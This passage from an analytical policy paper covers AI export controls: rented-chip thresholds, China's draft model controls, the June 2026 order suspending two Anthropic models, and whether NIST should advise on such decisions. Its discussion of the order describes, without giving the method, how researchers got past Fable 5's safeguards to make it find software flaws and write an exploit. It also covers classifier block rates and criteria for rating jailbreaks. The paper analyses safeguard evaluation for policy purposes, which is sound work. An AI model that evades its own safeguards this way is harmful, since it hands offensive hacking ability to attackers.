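Known arrangements are much larger than the threshold. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that TikTok's Chinese parent company gained this access through a Singaporean subsidiary and a data centre in Norway. Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold. A data centre that already provided this much computing power to a Chinese-owned company before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. But the need for a licence may depend on how ByteDance uses the chips, since it runs some of the world's largest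 recommender systems and also develops language models.

### Who could verify remote use

A data centre's operator can do the arithmetic easily because it knows how many chips it has and which customers have rented them. BIS lacks these records, so the rule makes data centres, chip factories and exporters responsible for investigating their customers, including who indirectly owns them. They have to discover, for instance, that a Singaporean customer belongs to a Chinese group. Unlike the January rule's testing requirement, this leaves much of the checking to companies that profit from the business.

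Operators also have to add up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as though they were one facility. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H200s at each of five sites. Each site provides a TPP of about 11 million, which is below the threshold, but the total is 55 million. If the sites are linked, the operator is far over the threshold. If they aren't, no site crosses it even though the company is renting 3,500 chips, but training one model on all of them would be harder. An inspector would need to examine the network to tell whether the sites are linked, and if each site had a different operator, the operators might not know about each other.

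According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has a tool for tracking chips and plans location checks for specialised cloud companies outside the United States, but has not given a start date. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to detect that a chip has moved from Norway to China, but location checks can't show who is using a chip that has stayed in Norway.

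The exemption for recommender systems is the hardest part to verify, because the same chips can train both recommenders and language models. An operator could ask the customer, inspect its software or look for differences in how the chips use power and exchange data. But a customer may lie, and many would refuse to let an operator read their code. Reliable methods for identifying the type of work from outside would help, and developing them is the kind of measurement problem NIST exists to study.

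### China's draft controls on models

The November rule also formally removed an American control on models themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the last days of the Biden administration, had required licences for the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. BIS can restrict particular models without a general threshold, as it did in its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

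On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, Chinese exporters must register transfers of these technologies in advance and state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

The reported thresholds for model weights include 10²⁶ training operations and 2 trillion parameters (roughly, individual weights), which an official would have to measure in different ways.

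Parameters are easy to count if the official has the model's files. Two trillion parameters take up about 4 terabytes at 16 bits each. The main difficulty is defining which parameters count, since many large models use only a fraction of them for any one piece of text. A model might have 2.5 trillion parameters but use only 100 billion at a time. A developer could also stop at 1.9 trillion to stay under the threshold, much as a chip designer can stop just below 21,000.

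The number of training operations can't be read from the finished model. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

A model that uses 1 trillion parameters at a time and trains on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold. An official would have to trust the developer's figure for the training data or check it against records of chip use. Ten thousand H200s running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed would take about 293 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so if the records showed them running for only 100 days, the model would probably be well below the threshold. The official would also need a rule on whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power that another model used to generate training data.

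These thresholds are far above the level at which the United States now regulates rented chips. A data centre with a TPP of exactly 12 million, working at the same 40%, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The comparison is slightly unfair because the American rule also addresses running models, which takes much less computing power than training them. Even so, a fairly small amount of computing power counts as "significant" under the November rule.

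The two governments also treat remote access differently. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua (2026) that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though licensing would be easier if a Chinese company kept the model on its own overseas cloud. Letting foreign customers use the model through an app or an API would not count. China would therefore leave remote use of its models unrestricted, while the United States now restricts some remote use of its chips.

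Like BIS, the Chinese ministries took advice from companies. The spokesperson said in answers published by ifeng.com (2026) that the ministries had consulted research institutes, industry associations and major companies beforehand, and that most of the proposed controls had specific technical indicators. The ministries also promised to remove technologies from the list as they became outdated.

Some of the proposed controls are based on capabilities. China would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of technology for finding security flaws with AI. These controls address officials' concerns more directly than a parameter threshold would. A threshold would presumably treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, since they share a base model, even though the newer one was more than twice as good at writing attack code. To tell them apart, an official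 would need a test like ExploitBench, with agreed tasks, budgets and error bars. Developers would lose some certainty, because they can count a model's parameters before they train it but can't test its hacking ability until afterwards.

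## The June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models

The United States had no general threshold for controlling AI models in June 2026, so the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by sending the company an is-informed letter. This is a notice to one company that a named item now needs an export licence. The order lasted 18 days, and it is still unclear what testing it was based on.

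### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, but gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. CyberScoop reported that Fable 5's safeguards passed requests on sensitive topics to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

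On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by researchers who had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed the next 24 hours from unnamed sources on both sides. At least five other companies contacted officials. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

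The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived less than a day after Amazon's call, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the requirement applied until further notice, with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

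The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic shut out its American customers too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Many users also reach a model indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) mentions internal company tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model automatically. If a hospital in Ohio used scheduling software built on Fable 5, Anthropic would see the software company's account, but not the Canadian nurse using the program.

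### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

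Lutnick formally withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described a new safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". It isn't clear how much the withdrawal depended on these promises and how much on the technical fix.

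Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Its safety depended mainly on who could use it, and officials could settle that with a list. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its safety depended on its safeguards. A way past those safeguards doesn't by itself explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a less restricted model.

Some news reports describe another motive. Semafor wrote that officials were worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the conflict partly concerned Anthropic's decision on 2 June to give 150 more organisations access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic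 says the government never raised Chinese access with it.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on two legal provisions. The first was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the section 1758 procedure for emerging technologies, which lets the department impose interim controls while it works on a permanent rule. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The expert presumably meant the interim power, since BIS had already adopted dozens of section 1758 controls by regulation.

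The second provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited this risk. But he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and the provision is a strange basis for a ban that also covered Canadians, since it concerns particular countries.

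The government had often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Both provisions apply to exports and transfers, so the department also had to treat the use of a model as one of these. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a law professor's analysis published three days after the order, separates three things that the government might have meant to control:

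- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because anyone who has them can run the model. But they stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Some of those employees might be the people best able to fix the safeguards.
- **The answers.** Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool could qualify, whether they came from an engineer or a model.
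- **Access.** Here the department would have to show that a foreigner who sends a question and receives an answer has received the model's technology, whatever the question was.

The third theory is the weakest, but the department needed it to justify stopping ordinary use. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can train its own model on them. But the essay's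 analogy implies that using a technology isn't always an export just because someone could laboriously extract the technology that way.

The department's own record also weakened its position. BIS had long held that remote use is not an export, and its advisory opinions saying so were still on its website, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote use, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority. BIS had a stronger legal basis for its 19 November 2026 rule on rented computing power, because that rule applied the licence requirement mainly to shipments of physical chips.

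Rozenshtein thought the order's legal framework was at least plausible, and the law firm Mayer Brown found some public evidence for the military-intelligence risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities. The firm also suggested that BIS might have meant to control dangerous answers rather than models in general, but Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not say which answers were the problem.

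Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to vacate, so courts may not decide whether such an order is lawful until the department sends another letter like it.

### How serious the bypass was

Administration officials gave several reasons for the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that one wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Another said that other companies' models didn't reach Mythos' level. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the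 government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the restrictions were also a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

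The officials were probably worried about the underlying model, which had unusual hacking abilities. If Amazon's researchers could find one way past the safeguards within days, someone else might find a broader one and gain access to those abilities.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and the order disproportionate. It says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

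Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Alex Stamos, former head of security at Facebook, also reviewed the research and sided with Anthropic, according to TechSpot (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

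Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the particular flaws in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the bypass. Anthropic had described the flaws as minor and previously known, so models may have seen some of them in their training data, and success on easy flaws doesn't show how well the same technique would work on hard ones. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but gave no scores. The government has published no evidence that the bypass exposed any of them.

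### What CAISI tested, and when

The public record contains some technical evidence for each decision, but very little of it comes from the government.

| Date | Decision | Known evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release went ahead | Red-teaming by the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers | Which US agencies took part, and their results |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for both models | Amazon's report and calls from other companies | Whether any government evaluator had reproduced the bypass |
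| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned to selected users | Lutnick's finding on diversion risks and safeguards | What tests, if any, supported the finding |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | A new safeguard, which CAISI tested | CAISI's methods, scores and own conclusions |

CAISI probably tested Fable 5 before its release, because it had a standing agreement with Anthropic to do so. Anthropic's statement of 12 June said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The statement named only "the US government", not CAISI. Anthropic later said that CAISI had tested the original safeguards, but didn't say whether this was before the release or after the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, while Axios' source said only that it had not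 objected. The second claim is weaker, since the government might not have finished examining the model.

It is also unclear whether anyone asked CAISI about Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter. Kessler's testimony, reported by S&P Global (2026), comes closest to an answer. He said that the order rested not on a phone call but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that it had not gone through an interagency review because is-informed letters don't require one. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was done elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. CAISI may have examined the report that Friday, or Kessler may have been describing only how the department normally divides the work.

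The only account of CAISI's later tests is Anthropic's, as CAISI does not appear to have published a report. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That phrase gives no measurement of their strength, and a reader can't tell how many attacks CAISI tried, how long it spent on them, or whether it thought the old safeguards were already good enough, a finding that would have undermined the case for the order.

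Anthropic gives one figure, that the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but does not attribute it to CAISI or state the number of trials. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a single failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A block rate of 99% could still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That claim matters more than the block rate, and an independent report could usefully have checked it. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

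### What a test could have answered by 12 June

Evaluators could have quickly checked whether other models could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. By the night of the order, Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the government's decision and said it had confirmed the same level of ability in GPT-5.5 and other models. CAISI could probably have done a similar check within a day if it had received the report on Thursday night.

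It takes longer to find out how much a bypass unlocks. One method is to run the same hacking tasks on Opus 4.8, on Mythos 5, and on Fable 5 with the bypass. Suppose Opus 4.8 solves 30 of 100 tasks and Mythos 5 solves 80. If Fable 5 with the bypass solves 33, the bypass recovers very little of the stronger model's advantage:

(33 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 6%

If it solves 70, it recovers 80% of that advantage, and the public has access to something close to Mythos 5. Error bars of several points wouldn't obscure a difference this large. CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after that model's release, so a week seems a reasonable estimate for the whole comparison. They could also have measured Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 before 9 June, since neither score depends on anyone finding a bypass, and the remaining runs might then have taken a weekend.

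Anthropic has since proposed that companies rate jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them. The comparison above would measure the added ability and, if the tasks were varied, the range of attacks. Red teamers could estimate the effort from their own attempts. Discoverability is harder to test, though Amazon's success within three days of the release was some evidence of it.

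No test before the release could have proved that nobody would get past the safeguards. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former Commerce under secretary for export administration, doubts that a permanent technical fix exists. Officials therefore had to decide how much risk to accept, and Hoefer describes two ways to do so. They could control a model only if it adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or they could control any model with a sensitive ability, whether or not others have it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defence under the first approach but almost irrelevant under the second. The second approach can cover nearly every frontier model, but it lets officials act before an ability has spread too far to contain.

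A model test could not settle other parts of the decision either. Officials needed intelligence to know whether a partner had links to China, and knowledge of their own networks to judge how soon the government's defences would be ready. They also had to weigh the harm to American companies and allies. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order.

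Officials who fear an imminent attack may reasonably restrict a model first and test it afterwards. A seven-day order would have given them time for most of the tests described here, and they could have renewed it if the results were bad. Lutnick's order had no end date. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked what criteria the department would use to lift it, in a letter released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026).

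## Should standards institutes advise on export controls and security decisions?

NIST had no formal part in setting the thresholds for chips, and it is unclear whether its testing centre examined the evidence against Anthropic's models before the Commerce Department restricted them. The case for giving a standards institute a larger part in such decisions has four premises:

1. The decisions turn on technical facts, such as what an item can do, whether buyers can find a substitute abroad, and whether anyone can measure a proposed threshold.
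2. The agencies that decide don't know enough of these facts.
3. A standards institute does know them, because it specialises in measurement, has access to companies and has a name for neutrality.
4. Using this knowledge would improve decisions by more than it would cost.

Many people believe that technical facts matter and that the government has too few experts, but they don't usually propose a standards institute as the remedy. Recent bills in Congress would get the expertise elsewhere.

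### How much of the decision is technical

*Blueprint for Action* (2021), by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, relied heavily on technical facts. It recommended denying China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. China bought 29% of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018, and none of the largest manufacturers were Chinese, so it would have struggled to replace the machines. The commission thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were already widely available. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that for models anyone can download, controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

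Companies and researchers raised a similar question in 2018, when BIS asked the public how to identify "emerging technologies" that needed controls. BIS listed 14 broad categories, including AI and quantum technology, and allowed 30 days for comments. It received more than 200 responses. The law firm Akin's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) called the task "complex, intellectually challenging and economically significant".

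*Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber, 2019) summarised stakeholders' main views. Associations representing the major research universities wanted the US Bureau of Industry and Security to consider whether other countries already had a technology, and to tie each control to a specific security concern. IBM supported a "narrow list" of new controls but objected that many of the categories included old technologies that were available worldwide. Physics and optics societies argued that most quantum technologies were too immature to control, and that existing rules already covered the exception, quantum sensors.

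An independent laboratory could check some of these claims, which would be worth doing because nearly all the commenters stood to lose something from broad controls. But other comments were about priorities. The physics and optics societies warned that requiring licences for foreign staff would exclude researchers in a field where the pool of specialists, in this case quantum specialists, is small and international. A laboratory might estimate how many people this would affect, but it couldn't determine how much research the country should give up to keep a secret.

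Export control decisions also depend on alliances, human rights and intelligence. The commission's plan for lithography machines required diplomats to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same policy. The commission also wanted controls on advanced chips used for mass surveillance, on human rights grounds. Other decisions depend on a secret report that a particular army is trying to buy the item.

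Technical facts seldom settle whether to impose an export control, but they can still rule out some of the options. If a foreign company sells an equally good product, an American control won't keep that product from a rival, and it may make things worse. Wolf (2024), who ran export administration at BIS under President Obama, argued in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that controls imposed by the United States alone eventually fail because they encourage companies to develop the technology elsewhere.

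### What the deciding agencies already know

NSCAI complained that the agencies protecting American technology suffered from "a dearth of technical talent". A 2023 review by the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee similarly found that BIS had apparently "not prioritized" hiring people with the necessary linguistic, technical or geopolitical expertise, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. A bill with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor would let BIS appoint 25 technical experts at competitive pay, according to the Office of Rep. Shreve.

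BIS does have expertise of its own, however. Timura and Toussaint (2026) note in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that it has historically valued technocratic expertise and that many of its officials stayed for decades. Besides its Emerging Technology Division, BIS has a division for AI, computers and telecommunications, whose director was the technical contact for the November 2026 rule on rented chips. It can also draw on outside advisory committees and on the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and helps review licences.

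The best evidence on BIS's capacity is *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. BIS gained 182 posts between 2013 and 2024, but 104 of them went to a new office for the security of communications technology and most of the rest went to enforcement. Export Administration, which writes the rules and reviews licences, gained one post.

BIS's Export Administration has since lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story in Transport Topics. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives licensing figures for 2025.

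| Measure | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration posts | 217 | 218 | Nearly a fifth of staff gone |
| Enforcement posts | 171 | 247 | not listed |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | 30,500 |
| Average processing time | not listed | 38 days | 62 days |

Licence applications per post in Export Administration rose from about 114 in 2013 to about 174 a decade later. Not everyone in the unit handles licences, but those who do must have had less time for each application or for studying new technologies.

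These figures are better evidence of a staff shortage than of a lack of technical knowledge. GAO counted posts and examined procedures, but it did not test whether BIS's engineers understood the products they reviewed. GAO found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016. BIS stated in a 2024 document that it needed more technical experts, but it did not give the auditors the model behind its numbers. BIS has since asked for more engineers, though Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that 38 of them would serve as expert witnesses in criminal prosecutions.

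The delays also have causes that technical advice wouldn't fix. Transport Topics' sources said BIS suspended licensing for months in early 2025, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied that the administration's closer control had caused a backlog, and blamed the fall in processed licences partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

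BIS may sometimes have the knowledge and not use it. In late 2025 it extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. According to Transport Topics, career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, though the person familiar with BIS disputed this too. China soon restricted exports of rare earth magnets, citing the rule among its reasons, and the administration suspended the rule under a trade truce. If the staff did give that warning, another from NIST might not have changed the outcome.

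The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) described a similar problem under the previous administration, claiming that BIS "routinely ignores key input" from the security and foreign policy agencies that help to review licences. The claim came from a critic who wanted much tighter controls on China. But if it was even partly right, BIS needed a reason to listen to its existing advisers more than it needed a new adviser.

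### What a standards institute would add

The Commerce Department comes closest to believing that a standards institute has the missing knowledge. It told CAISI to work with both industry and BIS, and Kessler pointed to CAISI when Congress asked about the analysis behind the Anthropic order. NIST is clearly qualified to answer some of the questions in export control, such as how to test a chip's maximum speed or whether a model's benchmark score is precise enough to use in a legal rule.

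A standards institute can be good at measurement without being good at judging threats. *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), a National Academies report from a committee chaired by former NIST director Patrick Gallagher, proposed that the government begin by identifying who is trying to use a technology against the United States, and how. This would take experts in intelligence, law enforcement and defence as well as in the technology. The committee wanted three White House councils to lead the work. It also criticised the Commerce Department for having separate bureaus for standards, exports and other subjects without a common strategy for managing risk. That is a good argument for more contact between NIST and BIS, but not for putting NIST in charge.

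NIST could give useful advice without judging threats if BIS asked it narrow questions. For example, if intelligence officers established that a foreign navy wants a certain type of sonar, NIST could say whether a laboratory can reliably tell that type from a civilian one. Under President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, by contrast, the National Security Agency judges both the threat and the measurement.

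A more serious difficulty is that much of the missing knowledge isn't about measurement. Matthew Borman, until recently a senior BIS official, said the bureau would benefit from more data on other countries' exports of sensitive goods, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Officials at the Defense and Energy departments told GAO that few of their staff could see BIS's reports on whether foreign buyers were trustworthy. NIST has no special knowledge of matters such as who owns a trading company in Hong Kong. Its advice would be most valuable on test methods, uncertainty and the abilities of AI models, which it knows more about than most agencies do.

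Other bodies could also provide technical advice. NSCAI wanted a network of federally funded and university-affiliated research centres to advise every agency on export controls. It also wanted BIS to consult its outside advisory committee on every proposed control on emerging technologies. *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Sen. Cramer's office, describes a bipartisan bill to create new advisory committees on chips, AI and other subjects. A House committee approved a related bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to LegiList.

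Advisory committees give officials access to people who design and sell the products. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS under President Obama, told senators that industry had the expertise the Commerce Department needed. He used to tell companies that "the government doesn't always get it right on its own", according to FreightWaves' *Exporters’ input ‘valuable’ to BIS*. But NIST's staff don't sell chips, so their opinion of where to set a threshold is easier to trust.

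NIST isn't neutral in every sense, since it has duties to assist industry and promote American dominance in AI standards. An American export-control official may not mind an adviser who favours the United States, but needs one who will say when a proposed control won't work. NIST would find that harder to say publicly after the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees both NIST and BIS, has announced the control.

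### What the advice might cost

Companies might tell NIST less if they thought BIS could use the information to restrict their sales. For example, a chip designer that explained how a buyer could reactivate disabled parts of a chip would help NIST write a better test, but would also give BIS a reason to require a licence. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, so it could lose more than most agencies if companies became wary of sharing information.

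The response to BIS's 2018 request suggests that the prospect of export controls doesn't stop companies from communicating with the government. Many wrote to BIS when it was about to restrict their products, because they hoped to influence the result. But they were sending arguments for publication, and companies may be less willing to hand over trade secrets. NIST could reduce this risk by promising in writing to give BIS its conclusions but to share a company's confidential data only with that company's consent.

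The institute's links with industry may also be getting more valuable. *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Powers, 2026), reported in November that the Commerce Department was concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry. Experts warned in 2020 that controls on emerging technologies would be ineffective and hard to follow without more input from companies (Export Compliance Daily, 2020).

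Helping to design export controls could also make foreign partners trust NIST less. Wolf told the commission that the United States must convince its allies that new controls address common threats and aren't a way to help American companies. If NIST helped to design the controls, German or Korean engineers might wonder whether its proposals for international standards were also meant to help those companies. But allies might find a control more persuasive if NIST published a test that their own institutes could repeat. This would work only if NIST sometimes published results that the American government didn't like.

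Advising on export controls would also create a conflict for NIST over standards committees. NIST wants American engineers to take part in them, and since 2022 BIS has allowed companies to share some controlled technology for standards work, even with blacklisted companies. The House review listed this permission among its concerns. As an adviser, NIST might have to help decide what American engineers could tell their Chinese colleagues at meetings it encourages them to attend.

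Then there is delay. Whether advice is worth having depends on how often it changes a decision, how much the change is worth and how much the advice costs:

net benefit = (share of controls changed × average gain per change) − average cost per control

Suppose NIST advises on ten controls a year, at a cost of $20 million each in staff time and delay, or $200 million in total. If BIS corrects two of the controls as a result, and each correction is worth $150 million, the country gains $300 million, for a net benefit of $100 million. If BIS accepts the advice in only one of the two cases, the gain is $150 million, for a net loss of $50 million. These figures are invented, and no one can price security this precisely, but they show how much the value of the advice depends on whether officials act on it.

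Better technical advice would also not have prevented some serious mistakes. When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Biden administration's rule on AI chips in May 2025, it didn't clarify whether overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences until it issued guidance a year later. A lawyer could have prevented this confusion, but a better way of measuring chips would not have helped. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that American companies may have sold an untold number of advanced chips while the requirement was unclear.

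### Four possible roles

NIST's influence would depend on whether it advised BIS informally, had to be consulted, published technical findings that BIS had to answer, or held a veto.

Suppose BIS wants to require a licence to export the weights of any AI model that solves at least 60% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. An American company has a model that solves 64, and in three weeks it will let anyone download it. Intelligence agencies believe that a foreign military unit is waiting for the release. NIST's evaluators look at the draft rule and find three problems:

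- With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on similar tasks runs from about 55% to 73%, so the model might fall below the threshold on a different set.
- The model solves only 52 tasks if it has half as much time, and the draft rule doesn't mention a time limit.
- A foreign model that anyone can already download solves 58 of the same tasks.

**Informal advice** is the fastest option. A BIS engineer calls a colleague at NIST, who describes the problems within two days. BIS adds a time limit and issues the rule. Nothing leaks, but nobody outside the two agencies learns about the foreign model, and BIS can ignore the problem it poses without explaining why. If the control fails, NIST can't easily show that it warned BIS.

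Mandatory consultation would create a record. BIS would have to send NIST the draft, wait perhaps ten days and keep the reply on file, where congressional committees and auditors could find it later. NIST staff with security clearances could also see the intelligence about the military unit.

The licensing system shows how a duty to consult can fall short. The Defense, Energy and State departments have a formal right to review licence applications and may propose conditions, such as limits on how a buyer can use a product. Defense officials told GAO about seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. The officials discovered the changes only when they looked up old licences as precedents. Reviewers also told GAO that they sometimes recommended refusing a licence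 just to start a dispute, because the dispute procedure gave them more information. A duty to consult NIST would therefore need to specify what BIS must share and what happens if BIS later changes its mind.

With **a published finding**, NIST describes the three problems publicly and BIS has to reply to each. BIS might agree to set a time limit. On the uncertain score, it could reply that it would rather control a model slightly below the threshold than miss one above it, which is a policy choice it is entitled to make. The foreign model is harder to answer, because BIS would have to say what a licence requirement could achieve when the military unit can already download something nearly as good. If the answer is secret, BIS could give it to the relevant congressional committees and publish only the fact that it had done so.

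Publication has risks too, because the military unit would learn about the foreign model and developers would learn that they can avoid the control by scoring 59. Writing, checking and responding to the finding might also take the full three weeks before the release. BIS could avoid the delay by imposing a temporary control at once and publishing the finding and its response within, say, 60 days.

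**A veto** would let NIST block the rule until it was satisfied with the measurement. The test would need about 600 tasks for the interval around a score of 64% to exclude 60%. Writing the other 500 could take months, and the model would be public for most of that time. If the military unit used the model in an attack, BIS would blame NIST for the delay, and NIST would respond that the poor test was BIS's fault.

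| Role | Time before the control starts | What the public learns | Who can hold BIS to account |
|---|---|---|---|
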